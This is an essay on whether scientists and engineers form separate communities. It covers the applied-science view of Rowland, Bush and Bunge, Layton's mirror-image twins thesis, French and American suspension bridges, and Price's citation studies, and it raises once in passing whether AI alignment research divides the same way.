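# Scientists and Engineers as Separate Communities, and Whether AI Alignment Research Divides the Same Way

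## The claim that engineering is applied science

Science is the systematic search for knowledge of how the world works. Engineering is the design, construction and upkeep of things that serve a practical purpose. Technology is a broader term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses it for all the means that people make for practical ends and the ways of thinking that produce them, so it includes both a bridge and the method of calculating whether the bridge will stand. Historians and philosophers often write "technology" where an engineer would write "engineering", but this seldom affects their arguments. An artefact is a thing made for a purpose, and design means deciding its form and how it works so that it serves a stated purpose.

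The most familiar account of how science and engineering relate is the applied-science view, that engineering consists mainly of putting scientific discoveries to use. This view helped shape American research policy after the Second World War, and many people who have never thought much about it still hold it. Historians of technology began attacking it in the 1960s, and some of them came to think that scientists and engineers form separate communities, meaning groups with their own training, societies, publications and standards of good work.

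### Activities and groups

Whether science and engineering are different activities is a separate question from whether scientists and engineers are different groups of people. The activities can overlap heavily even when the groups are separate. A physicist who builds a particle detector may spend years on design, and an engineer who measures how a new alloy cracks produces new knowledge of nature, yet the two may answer to different colleagues, who read different journals and give prizes for different things. A single group can also do both activities, as when the same four people in a small laboratory do the research and build the product.

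Science and engineering share more activities than most definitions allow. Radder (2019), in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, points out that experimenters design and build apparatus all the time, so design cannot be what separates engineering from science. Dropping definitions and studying whatever is called science does not help much either. At an institute for biomedical science, Radder observes, cleaners clean, a board meets, caterers serve lunch and researchers write articles. An observer who picks out the articles as the scientific part already has some idea of what science is.

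Groups are no easier to separate. The reference article *Technology, Philosophy of* describes a "technical community" that usually includes nearly all engineers and technicians, some research managers, and many scientists, so a boundary around it would divide scientists from one another. Finding out whether engineers form their own community requires knowing where they trained, what they read and whose approval they want, which an analysis of designing can't show.

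### Rowland and Bush

The more able defenders of the applied-science view believed that modern technologies such as radio rest on principles that no amount of tinkering would have turned up, so research has to come first. They also believed that when a technique works reliably, it does so because of some law of nature that scientists can establish on other grounds. On their view, getting from the law to a working device may take great ingenuity and a good deal of original research, but engineering has no foundations of its own.

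The terms "pure sciences" and "applied sciences" came from Europe. Samuel Taylor Coleridge brought them into English in 1817, according to Kaldewey and Schauz's *Transforming Pure Science into Basic Research*, a history of how Americans have talked about research. The Baltimore physicist Henry Rowland gave the most famous American statement of the ideal of pure science in August 1883, in an address to the physics section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

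In *A Plea for Pure Science*, Rowland complained that his countrymen called telegraphs and electric lights science. He compared the inventor to a cook, who benefits the world with a new dish but is not called a chemist. He argued that "to have the applications of a science, the science itself must exist." His strongest example was Michael Faraday, who discovered the principle behind electric lighting machinery and electric railways but died poor while others grew rich from it.

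Some of Rowland's other examples weaken his case. He held that the Chinese had used gunpowder for centuries without asking why it explodes, and had stagnated as a result. This is crude nineteenth-century prejudice, and in saying it Rowland conceded that a powerful technology had existed for centuries without the science. He also told of a boy who had to turn the valve of an early steam engine at every stroke and who, wanting to read, tied the valve to a moving part so that the engine worked it for him. Rowland meant the story to show that the purpose of applied science is to free people for thought, but the boy had applied no science.

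Rowland wanted something from his audience. He was tired, he told them, of seeing professors "degrading their chairs" with applied work, and he wanted universities to keep those chairs for people who studied nature for its own sake. Kaldewey and Schauz add that American advocates of pure science never really gave up the appeal to usefulness. They promised that pure science would be the origin of later applications. The applied-science view is what makes that promise good: if useful things flow from pure research, then a practical nation should pay for it. (Later critics have made much of such rhetorical uses of "applied science".)

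Vannevar Bush made a similar argument to a president sixty-two years later. Bush was not a pure scientist himself. He had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he was frustrated by how hard it was to apply new knowledge to national needs, and he ran the US government's wartime research office. The National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) calls his report the most influential on science policy in US history.

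Bush (1945) wrote in *Science The Endless Frontier* that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". It yields general knowledge, which he called scientific capital, and new products and processes must draw on it. This knowledge may not fully answer a particular practical problem, and applied research provides the complete answer. In the nineteenth century, Yankee mechanical ingenuity could go a long way by building on European discoveries. But by 1945, he thought, a country that relied on others for its basic science would make slow industrial progress whatever its mechanical skill, because basic research had become "the pacemaker of technological progress".

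The dating makes Bush's version harder to refute than Rowland's, since an eighteenth-century machine that owed nothing to science is hardly evidence against it. His own evidence is weaker than it looks, though. He noted that many leaders of radar development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war, but radar works by radio echoes, a principle that did not come from nuclear physics. The example shows that people trained as scientists were good at building radar, but Bush needed evidence about where the knowledge came from.

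Like Rowland, Bush was asking for money. He estimated that industry and government spent about six times as much on research as universities and research institutes in 1930, and nearly ten times as much in 1940, almost all of it on applied work. He proposed federal support starting at about $10 million a year and possibly rising to $50 million. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, argues that readers took the phrase about practical ends for a definition, when Bush's real criterion was the attempt to find more general laws. That reading led to the idea of a radical separation between basic and applied science. Stokes adds that Bush encouraged this idea himself by warning that applied work drives out pure work wherever the two mix. The warning is a reason to house the two kinds of researcher apart, and it may have separated them as much as any difference in their work did.

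Officials still use the policy argument. In *Winning the Race for the Future* (2025), the National Science Board puts the return on federal basic research at 140 to 210 percent and maintains that industry cannot do this research alone. A return that large would be a good reason to pay for research, but it would not show how much of what engineers know comes from it.

### Bunge's version

Mario Bunge, an Argentine physicist who became a philosopher, gave the most careful version of this view. In *Technology as Applied Science*, Bunge (1966) complained that philosophers had neglected technology, probably because they mistook it for a set of crafts without theory. He called it applied science to credit it with theories worth philosophers' attention, though the title sounds like a demotion of engineers.

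According to Radder, Bunge holds that people can use the same methods and theories either to increase knowledge or to increase welfare and power. Cytology, the study of cells, is pure science, while cancer research is applied science. Scientists look for laws, which describe what happens, and technologists use laws as the foundation for rules, which prescribe what to do. For example, it is a law that iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. One rule based on this law is that anyone who wants to demagnetize an iron bar should heat it past that temperature. Another is that anyone who wants to keep a magnet should not heat it that far.

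Bunge argued that a true law can justify a rule, but that the success of a rule cannot justify a law. His example was the telescope, whose makers rely heavily on geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines. This theory is false, and wave optics is nearer the truth. Telescope makers also depend on skills, such as lens grinding, that use no scientific theory. The telescope works anyway, so its success cannot be evidence that the theory behind it is true.

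This is a good argument for the one-way claim, but it also contains a point against it. The telescope maker prefers a false theory to a truer one because the false one is simpler and accurate enough for the purpose, a standard that the laws of optics do not contain.

Bunge had a partial answer, because he did not think that all technological theory comes from science. He distinguished substantive theories, which give knowledge about the object acted on, from operative theories, which deal with the action itself. In aviation, a theory of how air flows over a wing is substantive, and it is largely fluid dynamics applied to a particular shape. A theory of how to schedule aircraft and crews so that few planes stand idle is operative, and it does not follow from any law of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bunge held that operative theories arise within applied research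 and get their method from science: the people who make them build idealized models, introduce theoretical concepts and correct the result against data. For Bunge, then, "applied science" covers the application of scientific method as well as scientific results. That makes his view much more defensible than Rowland's, but also a good deal weaker, since someone can use the method of science without using any of its findings.

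Historians replied that steam engines, water-power devices, mechanical clocks and many metalworking techniques were developed without help from scientific theory. Radder describes three answers open to a defender of Bunge. Many of these cases date from the eighteenth century or earlier, so they may only limit the period to which the view applies. Some of the inventors may also have used scientific method even where they had no theory to apply. Finally, the defender can treat the view as a definition, under which anything that does not rest on science is craft, not technology. Bunge did class Roman engineering among the practical arts. Counterexamples cannot refute the view if it is a definition, but then it is no longer an empirical claim about engineering. How much of engineers' work rests on science would still have to be investigated.

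Radder himself raises the opposite objection, that Bunge makes scientists look too unlike engineers. A fundamental theory such as quantum mechanics predicts little until somebody adapts it to a particular experiment, and physicists do this with rules of thumb, convenient approximations and numbers fitted to earlier measurements. Radder cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who found laser physicists using at least six models of a single effect, the natural broadening of spectral lines. They regarded the models as complementary, each suited to its own few kinds of experiment. Bunge himself considered such methods typical of technology. The objection seems right about methods but less convincing about aims, since a physicist may use a rough approximation to test whether a theory holds, while an engineer uses the same approximation to build an amplifier that works.

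Bunge's case also has a gap that matters for any claim about communities. He wrote of differences in the "outlook and motivation" of scientists and technologists, which are facts about people, but he inferred these attitudes from their activities. As Radder notes, he offered no surveys or interviews.

### What is and what ought to be

Others drew a sharper line. The philosopher Henryk Skolimowski, writing in the same year as Bunge, held that science concerns what is and technology what is to be. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and early artificial intelligence, similarly wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that scientists deal with how things are and engineers with how they ought to be. This "ought" need not be moral, since a bridge ought to carry forty tonnes simply because somebody wants to drive lorries over it. Science can also concern the future, as when an astronomer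 predicts an eclipse, but nobody has decided that the eclipse should happen.

Skolimowski also gave technology a single aim of its own. *Comments on Skolimowski's Paper* (Jarvie, 1966) summarizes his view as that science progresses toward truth and technology toward efficiency. Efficiency is ambiguous, because an engine can be efficient in fuel, weight or cost, and someone has to decide which of these counts. The broader aim of usefulness doesn't clearly separate technology from science either. Radder mentions the Philips electronics laboratories, where research between 1947 and 1972 did not always aim at immediate applications, while applicants for grants in pure science now routinely promise benefits to society.

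Bunge's answer and Simon's are compatible, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one moderate and the other radical. This is because Skolimowski and Simon were discussing engineers' goals, while Bunge was mostly discussing their methods. Bunge also distinguished science from technology by their goals.

A small calculation shows how both can be true. A beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other sags by FL³/3EI, where F is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a quantity that grows with the thickness of the beam. A scientist can hang a known weight on a beam of known dimensions, measure the sag and work out E. An engineer designing a balcony sets a limit on the sag, say five millimetres, and works out that I must be at least FL³/3E divided by five millimetres. The formula comes from mechanics, as Bunge would expect, but the five-millimetre limit depends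 on what people will tolerate under their feet, which no experiment on beams alone could reveal.

The two answers are compatible unless one takes engineering to be merely applied science, with nothing of substance left to do once the formula is known. Someone still has to decide whether the balcony should hang from the wall or stand on posts, what to make it of, and how much margin to leave for bad workmanship. Historians took up the question of whether the ability to make these decisions is a body of knowledge in its own right, which neither Bunge's distinction nor Simon's resolves.

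### Why historians of technology objected

The history of technology had only recently become an organized field. Melvin Kranzberg and others founded the Society for the History of Technology in 1958, and its journal, *Technology and Culture*, first appeared the next year. The journal published Bunge's paper in 1966, in the same volume as Jarvie's comments on Skolimowski, so historians of technology could read the best statement of the applied-science view in their own journal.

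They had an intellectual reason to resist this view. If it is correct, the decisive part of any machine's history happened earlier, in a laboratory, and the machine's historian only has to trace how the discovery reached the workshop. People who had spent years studying clockmakers and ironmasters found that this did not describe their material. Bunge's definition seemed even worse to them, because it excluded most of the technology humans have ever used.

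Historians of technology had an equally clear professional reason for their view. The history of science already had its own society, journals and university posts. If technology was a by-product of science, its history was a minor branch of a field that other people ran. It was easier to justify hiring separate historians of technology if the subject had its own knowledge and practitioners. This motive doesn't refute their findings, just as Rowland's wish for better-funded physics doesn't refute his, but it is a reason to check their evidence as closely as his. The best-known reply came from the historian Edwin Layton, who shifted the argument from the logic of laws and rules to the communities in which scientists and engineers work.

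AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The historians' question is worth asking about this field because it also has theorists, who reason about idealized agents, and experimenters, who train and test existing models.

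## Layton's case for two communities with opposite rankings

Edwin Layton published *Mirror-Image Twins* in *Technology and Culture* in 1971, five years after Bunge's paper in the same journal. He had trained in social and intellectual history and had studied American engineers as a profession since the 1950s, particularly where their loyalties lay. While Bunge had asked how a law of nature can support a practical rule, Layton asked who made the laws and the rules, and what those people thought of one another.

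Layton's central criticism of the applied-science view was that it treats science and technology as "different functions performed by the same community". He wrote that "they constitute different communities", each with its own goals and values. The historian Eda Kranakis, once his teaching assistant, quotes this criticism in *Edwin T. Layton, Jr*, the Society for the History of Technology's memoir of his career.

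If there are two communities, someone in the technological one has to notice a scientific discovery, decide it is worth having and rework it, and people there may also produce knowledge that no scientist has. But having separate communities does not by itself refute the applied-science view. Dentists, for example, have their own schools, societies and journals, yet much of what they know comes from biology. Layton therefore had to show that engineers wanted something different from knowledge, and that they altered what they took from science.

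### From the workshop to the college

Layton begins around 1800, when American technology was a craft. Millwrights and ironworkers learned by word of mouth while working beside a master. By 1900 the leading engineers had a college education, belonged to national societies and read a technical literature, all of which Layton argued they had modelled on science. They had also adopted scientists' division of labour between theory and experiment. In his words, the American technological community was by then "well on the way to becoming a mirror-image twin" of the scientific one.

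The history of American engineering schools broadly fits this, though the change was less tidy, since some engineers were studying French mathematics in the 1820s and others were still learning from a master on the job sixty years later. According to Downey's *Low Cost, Mass Use* (2007), the military academy at West Point began training engineers in 1817, with instructors from France and textbooks in French. Most civil engineers of the time learned on the job, many of them on the Erie Canal. Rensselaer, an independent polytechnic, awarded degrees in civil engineering from 1835. During the Civil War, Congress approved federal support for colleges of agriculture and the mechanic arts, and the country had seventy academic engineering programmes by 1872 and eighty-four by 1880.

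It is less clear that engineers copied their institutions from science. American civil engineers founded a national society in 1852 and mechanical engineers founded theirs in 1880, while American physicists did not have one until 1899. Law and other professions offered another model. Downey and Lucena (2005), in *Engineering Cultures*, describe how British engineers used the professional society to claim a place beside law, medicine and the clergy. A society that checks a candidate's practical experience before admitting him is more like a body of lawyers than a learned academy. Layton's comparison works better for the colleges and the technical papers, where engineers adopted the equations and controlled experiments of physics. "Twin" may overstate the resemblance, but engineers who borrowed from lawyers as well as physicists were, if anything, more independent of science than Layton's argument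 requires.

### The mirror

Layton used the image of a mirror in his title because scientists and technologists shared many values but ranked them in opposite order. Both communities valued theory, experiment and useful results. In the physical sciences, the most abstract and general work brought the most prestige, so mathematical theorists, from Newton to Einstein, stood at the top and people who worked on instruments or applications stood near the bottom. In the technological community, successful designers and builders ranked highest and pure theorists lowest. Layton attributed the reversal to the communities' different purposes, since scientists seek to know and technologists seek to do.

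This is a claim about prestige, so it can hold even where the activities of physicists and engineers overlap.

Rowland's address of 1883 is a very clear example of the scientists' ranking. He put Faraday at the top and the inventor on a level with cooks. A letter from Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the builder of the Great Western Railway, shows the engineers' ranking. Downey and Lucena (2004) quote it in *Knowledge and Professional Identity in Engineering*. Brunel told a young colleague to study French authors on abstract science as much as he liked, but never to read them on practical mechanics, because a few hours in a blacksmith's and wheelwright's shop "will teach you more". Brunel was British, and Layton was writing about Americans, but Kranakis found much the same attitude in the United States, where engineers' main concern was to make things that worked and sold.

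Letters and speeches by famous men don't establish whom thousands of less famous ones respected. It would be better to know who received the medals and presidencies in each community, and for what. Kranakis calls the claim that engineers had become a twin of the scientific community obvious in retrospect and uncontroversial. This seems right about the colleges and societies. The claim that the two communities had opposite rankings is bolder and needs more support, although it has become well known. McCray (2012), in *Science vs. Technology, Redux and Again*, lists the mirror-image twins among the ideas that new graduate students are required to discuss.

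### What engineers did with the theory of beams

Layton accepted that engineers borrowed from science. By 1900, he argued, they had a group of engineering sciences. Some, such as the study of how gears and linkages move, had grown out of engineering practice. Others had grown out of physics, including the strength of materials, which is the harder case for Layton because it looks so much like applied science.

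The strength of materials deals with how much load a beam, column or plate can carry before it breaks or bends too far. In the earlier example, a beam of length L is fixed at one end and a load F hangs from the other, so the top of the beam stretches and the underside shortens. The stress can be found by treating the beam as a set of thin fibres running along its length, each resisting in proportion to how far it has stretched or shortened. In a symmetrical beam, the fibres halfway down keep their original length. Setting the total turning effect of the fibres equal to that of the load gives a stress of FLy/I in the outermost fibre at the fixed end, where y is the distance from the middle of the beam to its surface and I is the quantity, growing with thickness, that also governs how far the beam sags.

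An engineer can use this to work out, for example, that making a rectangular beam twice as deep cuts the stress to a quarter. To find out how much stress is safe, the engineer breaks samples of the material in a testing machine and divides the stress at which they break by a safety factor that allows for flaws, poor workmanship and careless users.

Nearly every ingredient came from science: the proportion between force and stretch (Hooke's law), the balance of forces, the calculus and the controlled experiment. But engineers left out the explanation of why solids resist stretching at all. In the 1820s several mathematicians and physicists tried to derive that explanation from forces between molecules, and their successors argued for decades about whether a simple elastic solid needs one constant or two to describe it. An engineer designing an iron girder could ignore the argument. The fibres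 were a convenience for calculation, since cast iron contains none, and engineers measured breaking strength with a testing machine because nobody could yet derive it from molecules.

We would expect this if the two communities ranked work in opposite ways. Physicists would rate a theory of molecular forces above a rule for beams because it is more general, while engineers would rate the rule higher because someone can build with it. But the difference in aims is enough to explain the same result. People who have to put up a girder by next year will use the rule whatever they think of theorists. So the example is good evidence that engineers rework what they borrow, but weaker evidence about whom they admired. Layton's 1974 article, *Technology as Knowledge*, went further and argued that technologists have their own system of knowledge.

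Claude-Louis Navier is hard to place in either of Layton's two communities, because he was both a distinguished theorist and a practising engineer. He worked on the molecular theory of elasticity in the early 1820s. In 1826, as a professor at the French state school for engineers of bridges and roads, he published lectures that put the strength of materials into a form builders could use.

### The pecking order

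Layton's two rankings each concern whom a community honours among its own members. Outsiders may also rank one community above the other, and Layton came to think that the view of technology as applied science had encouraged them to do so. The Society for the History of Technology's memoir reports his observation that the view's "latent function", an effect its supporters did not announce, was to set up a "pecking order" with science above technology. That order in turn put historians of science above historians of technology.

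Layton had taught for ten years in the first American graduate programme to combine the history of science and technology, so he shared his colleagues' professional stake in technology's independence. Some historians think this stake distorted what he and his colleagues saw. Mody (2020), in *Historical Studies in Which Sciences?*, describes a charge by Paul Forman, a historian of physics. Forman held that Western culture valued science above technology until about 1980 and then abruptly stopped doing so, and that historians of technology missed the change because they were preoccupied with proving technology's independence.

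Mody doubts that the break was so sharp, since academic patenting and much else that supposedly began in 1980 was already growing in the later 1960s. Mody also cites the historian David Hounshell for the view that the ideal of pure science owed much to anxiety among physicists and chemists, who thought the public and the courts were siding with inventors and engineers. If so, the pecking order of Rowland's time was more his wish than an established fact, and the public probably ranked Edison above any physicist in America. This weakens the idea that science has always looked down on engineering from a secure position. It is still compatible with Layton's two internal rankings, which would give each side a reason to feel undervalued by the other.

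Layton (1977) softened the contrast in *Technology and Science, or “Vive La Petite Difference”*, calling science and technology "strikingly similar" to a first approximation. He thought they had been growing closer since the Renaissance in their methods, their organization and even how their practitioners saw themselves. He wrote that it is quite proper to treat them as the same in some contexts. He compared the remaining difference to that between the sexes, which is small but can matter a great deal.

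A community with less public standing than its rival has a motive to adopt the rival's standards. American engineering schools did something like this after the Second World War. Following the Grinter Report, a 1955 study, they rebuilt their courses around the engineering sciences and cut back practical work, in many cases to nothing. Downey and Lucena cite the historian Bruce Seely's finding that professors seeking federal research money led the change. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 helped the reformers, because the American public took it for a triumph of science rather than engineering. Professors who depend on research grants have more reason than bridge builders to value general theory. Layton's ranking may therefore fit practising engineers better than it fits the people who have taught them since the 1950s.

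### Shop culture and school culture

Four years before *Mirror-Image Twins*, Monte Calvert published a history of American mechanical engineers in which they do not look like one community. As Downey recounts it, Calvert described a long struggle between a "shop culture" and a "school culture". The shop culture's leaders were gentlemen and entrepreneurs who had served apprenticeships in machine shops. They believed that engineers are born and that shop work reveals who they are. The school culture belonged to the new colleges, whose teachers believed they could turn large numbers of average students into engineers.

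The shop men largely controlled the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Its first president, Robert Thurston, became the go-between. At Cornell University he expanded the engineering faculty from seven members to forty-three and published research that brought mathematical theory to engineering practice, while still running a school that the shop elite could tolerate. By 1902 a professor in Illinois could claim, with some truth, that an engineer needed a technical education to practise properly.

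In Layton's account, a community has its own training and its own standards of good work. But in 1880 American mechanical engineers had two kinds of training and could not agree on which produced good engineers. Perhaps Layton mistook the side that won this dispute for the whole community.

The best reply is that the two sides disagreed much more about how to train engineers than about what engineers were for. Thurston mixed shop-work with class-work, and in an 1893 report on technical education he wanted to exclude the liberal arts as a distraction. This was not a plan to rank pure theorists highest. One would also expect such a quarrel while a craft is turning into a college profession, and Layton had said only that the community was "well on the way". He later found a similar struggle, between millwrights and trained engineers, when he studied the hydraulic turbine. The reply seems to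 save his claim that engineers ranked designers and builders above theorists, though it makes 1900 look early as a date for a finished community.

But this reply doesn't address a problem at the top of the engineers' ranking. The shop elite were businessmen as well as designers. Downey and Lucena quote the historian Terry Reynolds, who found that by the middle of the twentieth century many American engineers judged their professional standing by their position in the company. They had come to value the approval of superiors more than that of technical peers. The sociologist Peter Meiksins calls American engineers "a house divided", with an elite that counted success in promotions and a rank and file that kept mass production running. If the most admired engineer in a firm is a vice-president who has not designed anything for twenty years, the designer does not rank highest.

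Layton knew about this tension, and his book *The Revolt of the Engineers*, also published in 1971, opens with a chapter on the engineer and business. But the tension makes his two communities less alike than the word "twins" suggests. A university physicist's reputation depended on other physicists, while an engineer could succeed by impressing an employer who knew little engineering.

### French engineers and the suspension bridge

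The most serious difficulty for Layton comes from France, and Kranakis supplied much of the evidence. Her 1997 book, *Constructing a Bridge*, compares early suspension bridges by two men who worked in almost opposite ways, the Pennsylvania judge James Finley and Navier.

In 1801 Finley built a bridge with a level roadway hanging from iron chains. He patented the design and published instructions that a country builder could follow without mathematics. For a span of 150 feet, the builder marked out 150 inches on a board fence and drew a level line for the roadway. He then fixed a slack thread at two points a little over 23 inches above the ends of the line, and tied equal weights to it where the joists would hang. The thread took the shape that the chain would take, so the builder could measure the length of each hanger on the fence.

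Navier went to Britain in the early 1820s, at the French government's expense, to study the suspension bridges there, and in 1823 he published a long report with a mathematical theory. The elementary part of such a theory concerns a chain of span L that dips by d in the middle and carries an even load of w per foot. The chain pulls inwards on its supports with a force of wL²/8d. If the dip is a sixth of the span, which is close to Finley's proportion, this force is three-quarters of the whole load. Finley's thread had to be used separately for each bridge, while the formula covers all of them and shows that halving the dip doubles the force.

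Navier then designed a grand suspension bridge over the Seine in Paris. In 1826, when it was nearly finished, the masonry that anchored the chains shifted, a water main burst nearby, and workmen took the bridge down before it opened. One of Finley's bridges, near Philadelphia, had also failed, collapsing under a drove of cattle in 1811, so Navier's failure is weak evidence that theorists were worse at designing bridges.

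Kranakis was more interested in what each country's engineers expected of a good design. In passages that Downey and Lucena quote, she concludes that the French thought mathematical theory "should precede and guide" both experiment and design, while the Americans thought that experiment and practice should guide design, and that theory should emerge from them. The Americans neglected mathematics almost to the point of hostility. French institutions supported the French attitude. The elite engineering schools, which ranked above the universities, admitted students through a very hard mathematics examination, and their best graduates went on to senior state posts. Late in the century Gustave Eiffel boasted that the French had surpassed the British "by far in the theory".

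These French engineers seem to have valued mathematics much as physicists did. Layton attributed the reversed ranking to the difference between knowing and doing. The French engineers also built roads and bridges, so by his explanation they should have reversed the ranking too.

Layton's subtitle limits his article to nineteenth-century America, so a defender could leave France out of it. His description of the American communities would still hold, but the nature of engineering alone couldn't explain their opposite rankings, because the same reversal didn't occur in France.

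A better defence separates the knowledge a group prizes from the people it honours. According to Downey and Lucena, the French engineers who reached the state administration had the highest-ranked occupation in the country. The state selected them for their mathematics, and they used mathematics to justify their authority, but their job was to give France its transport, communications and energy. Even on Kranakis's account, theory was meant to guide design. So the engineer whom the French honoured most was a public builder who had mastered mathematics, and he was still expected to produce something different from a physicist.

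This defence supports Layton's claim that the two groups pursued different ends, but not his claim that their rankings were opposite, at least for France. Navier entered the Academy of Sciences in 1824, and after losing his bridge he took a chair at the École Polytechnique, the leading engineering school. Finley had no comparable way to become eminent in bridge-building except by building bridges.

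### Germany, Britain and the limits of national character

Nineteenth-century German engineers argued much of Layton's case against the applied-science view several generations before he did. They wanted a field of "scientific technology", separate from pure science and from rule of thumb, and they insisted that technical science was not the same as applied science. The historian Karl-Heinz Manegold, whom Downey and Lucena quote, says that they held this view in conscious opposition to the École Polytechnique. They argued that the engineer would be "scientifically bankrupt" if "scientific" merely meant "mathematical". Their motive was also like his, since they hoped to raise the standing of their profession through its schools.

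In 1870 a report by the Institution of Civil Engineers observed that in Britain it was not the custom to consider theoretical knowledge absolutely essential, which fits Layton's ranking well. British and American engineers were both suspicious of theory, but they disagreed about what should replace it. The historian John Brown compared their drawings and found that British engineers used them to work out original designs and left much of the making to skilled craftsmen. Americans came to use dimensioned drawings to control production, and so to shift power from workers to engineers who were also managers. The phrase "the successful designer or builder" covers both groups only because it is rather vague.

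The sociologists Meiksins and Chris Smith concluded from such wide variety that no definition of an engineer would apply to all industrial capitalist countries. Downey and Lucena do not go that far, but they warn against replacing the idea of one engineering character with the idea of four national ones, since engineers in one country may differ more from each other than from engineers abroad. Kranakis likewise attributes the contrast she found to social and institutional factors rather than to a French or American temperament.

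Downey and Lucena prefer to say that engineers respond to the values that dominate where they work, whether or not they share them. A French student who disliked mathematics still had to pass the examination. The founders of the École Centrale, a private school that opened in Paris in 1829, wanted to train engineers for industry and challenge the École Polytechnique, but they kept mathematics at the top.

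Layton's thesis is easier to defend as a claim about what earned respect in each community. It then requires only that American engineers had to point to something that worked to earn the respect of other engineers, and that physicists had to point to something else to earn the respect of their peers. Not every American engineer has to have looked down on theorists. But what earns respect depends on examinations, employers and sources of money, so it can change when they do, even if engineers' work stays the same.

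## Papers and products: how each community communicates

Layton's evidence about what earned respect came largely from what eminent men said and wrote. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, preferred evidence he could count. He thought that scientists mainly produce papers and technologists mainly produce things, and he looked for signs of this difference in papers' references.

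### Counting references

Price used a new citation index that listed the works cited in a large sample of papers from 1961. A typical scientific paper had about fifteen references. He wanted to know how old the cited papers were, because people who build on one another's latest results should cite a lot of recent work.

Recent papers also collect citations simply because there are more of them. Price estimated that the scientific literature doubled every thirteen and a half years. At that rate, nearly a quarter of all the papers ever published are less than five years old, so they would receive nearly a quarter of all references even if authors drew evenly on the whole literature. After Price allowed for this growth, a paper two and a half years old still collected about six times as many citations a year as an old one. He guessed that roughly half of all references went to a small group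 of recent papers, while the other half were spread over everything earlier. He called this group the research front, meaning the newest work in a field, before it has entered textbooks and general training.

Price's clearest example was the literature on N-rays, a kind of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903 but that does not exist. Price could follow the field from beginning to end through its 200 papers. About half the references in each paper went to the forty or so papers just before it, and occasional reviews covered the older ones. Since even this literature had a research front, Price was measuring how closely researchers follow one another's work, not how good the work is. This is more useful for studying communities than a measure of quality would be.

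Price (1965), in *Is Technology Historically Independent of Science?*, imagined placing fields on a scale of this kind, with particle physics and molecular biology at the top and the branches of biology that classify species toward the bottom. He thought Assyriology, the study of ancient Mesopotamia, might come near the top.

*The Information-Seeking Habits and Practices of Engineers*, a 1991 review by the NASA researcher Pinelli, reports Price's finding that authors in technical journals cite less earlier work than scientists do, and that much of what they cite is their own. In *The Chicago lectures*, a series for educational radio, Price put the number at about five references per paper in technology and clinical medicine, compared with a normal fifteen or so. He compared technical journals to newspapers, which report events without building on what other newspapers have printed, and did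 not think the difference was just a custom about footnotes. If engineers build on one another's work, they must do it somewhere other than in print.

Classifying beetles ranks low on Price's scale, though almost anyone would call it science, so loosely connected references cannot show that a field is technology. The age of references doesn't cleanly separate science from technology either. R. E. Burton and R. W. Kebler tentatively found in 1960 that the literature of mechanical, chemical and metallurgical engineering went out of date about as fast as that of physics, while papers in mathematics and botany lasted much longer. Price's case about technology therefore rests mainly on how few references engineers give and how often they cite themselves.

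Price's definitions also settle part of the question in advance. He took publication to be the end product of science, since papers are what a historian can count, and he treated anyone who had ever written or co-written a paper in a scientific journal as a scientist. By these definitions, Henry Cavendish, who left most of his electrical research unpublished, is a pathological case, and an engineer becomes a scientist by publishing once. The definitions also make it unsurprising that science accumulates in print. But they don't imply that engineers who publish will ignore one another's papers, so that is a real finding.

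### Two research fronts

In a February 1968 lecture to students and schoolteachers in Dallas, translated into Polish as *Czym się różni nauka od techniki*, Price summed up the difference with the slogan that scientists want to write but not to read, while technologists want to read but not to write. He observed that scientists beat their rivals by publishing first. Technologists do it by making and selling a product before anyone can copy it, and publishing a result early is the last thing they want.

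Technologists do not want to read what scientists write. Price said that the young Edison could read Michael Faraday's papers on electricity with almost no preparation, but could not have followed James Clerk Maxwell's mathematical version of Faraday's theory. Price thought that technologists since then have wanted science in the condensed form that colleges teach. They also want a stock of odd facts. Edison tested job applicants at his laboratory on how to tan leather, where the best cotton comes from, and what the air weighs in a room thirty feet by twenty by ten (about 450 pounds). An inventor who knows many such facts may combine two of them in a way no rival has thought of.

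According to Price, scientists had mostly stopped reading papers by 1968. Those at the research front telephoned one another and met at conferences, in small groups that he called invisible colleges. They wrote their papers afterwards, for students, and by the time a paper came out, the people whose opinion mattered already knew what was in it.

Price drew from this a model in which science and technology grow side by side, with new science coming mostly from recent science and new technology mostly from existing technology. They interact only weakly, through education. Technologists use the science they learned at school, and scientists use the technology they grew up with. The engineers who calculated the stresses in iron girders fit this model well, since they used the mechanics they had learned at college and took no part in the dispute over molecular forces.

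Price acknowledged that the two fronts sometimes meet. In the seventeenth century, instruments from the craft tradition, such as telescopes and air pumps, helped overturn the old science, and in his own time science had produced penicillin and the transistor. He regarded these as impressive exceptions and warned against treating the transistor as typical of how science affects technology. The twelve-point version of the model that Pinelli summarizes limits direct exchange between the fronts to "special and traumatic cases".

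In this model, science reaches engineers through their schooling, so a discovery affects design only after it has entered the curriculum and the students who learned it have found jobs. That could easily take fifteen years. The applied-science view doesn't require this delay, and later researchers have used the citations in patents to test which view is more accurate.

Price's evidence is much stronger for the scientific half of the model than for the technological half. He could see the research front of physics in its references. He had no comparable record for technology because, by his own account, technologists keep quiet, and their papers showed no research front. In place of that evidence, he asserted that every historian of technology knows that innovations come mainly from earlier innovations. Most of them probably did believe this in 1968, but they had been arguing for technology's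 independence from science for a decade.

The model also led Price to an unexpected conclusion, that governments should keep funding pure science. He told his audience that scientists who promise that the newest accelerator will help to make useful things are lying for the good of pure science, and he traced the tradition back to Archimedes. He supported the funding because, he said, about four in five of the people who complete advanced training in science leave the universities for work in industry and government, and only people who do research can train them well. Price thus reached Bush's recommendation without relying on Bush's premise. Pure scientists could keep their grants even if the applied-science view was false, which may have made it easier for them to give up that view.

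### From text to object

Thomas Allen, who studied research and development laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason to expect engineers' documents to be poor material to build on. He traced the information going into and coming out of each kind of work. Scientists and engineers both take in a great deal of information, and Allen thought their needs at this stage were much alike. In Pinelli's account of the model, they differ in what they produce. Scientists read text and produce text that other scientists can use directly, so librarians who want to help them only have to collect the papers and make them easy to find.

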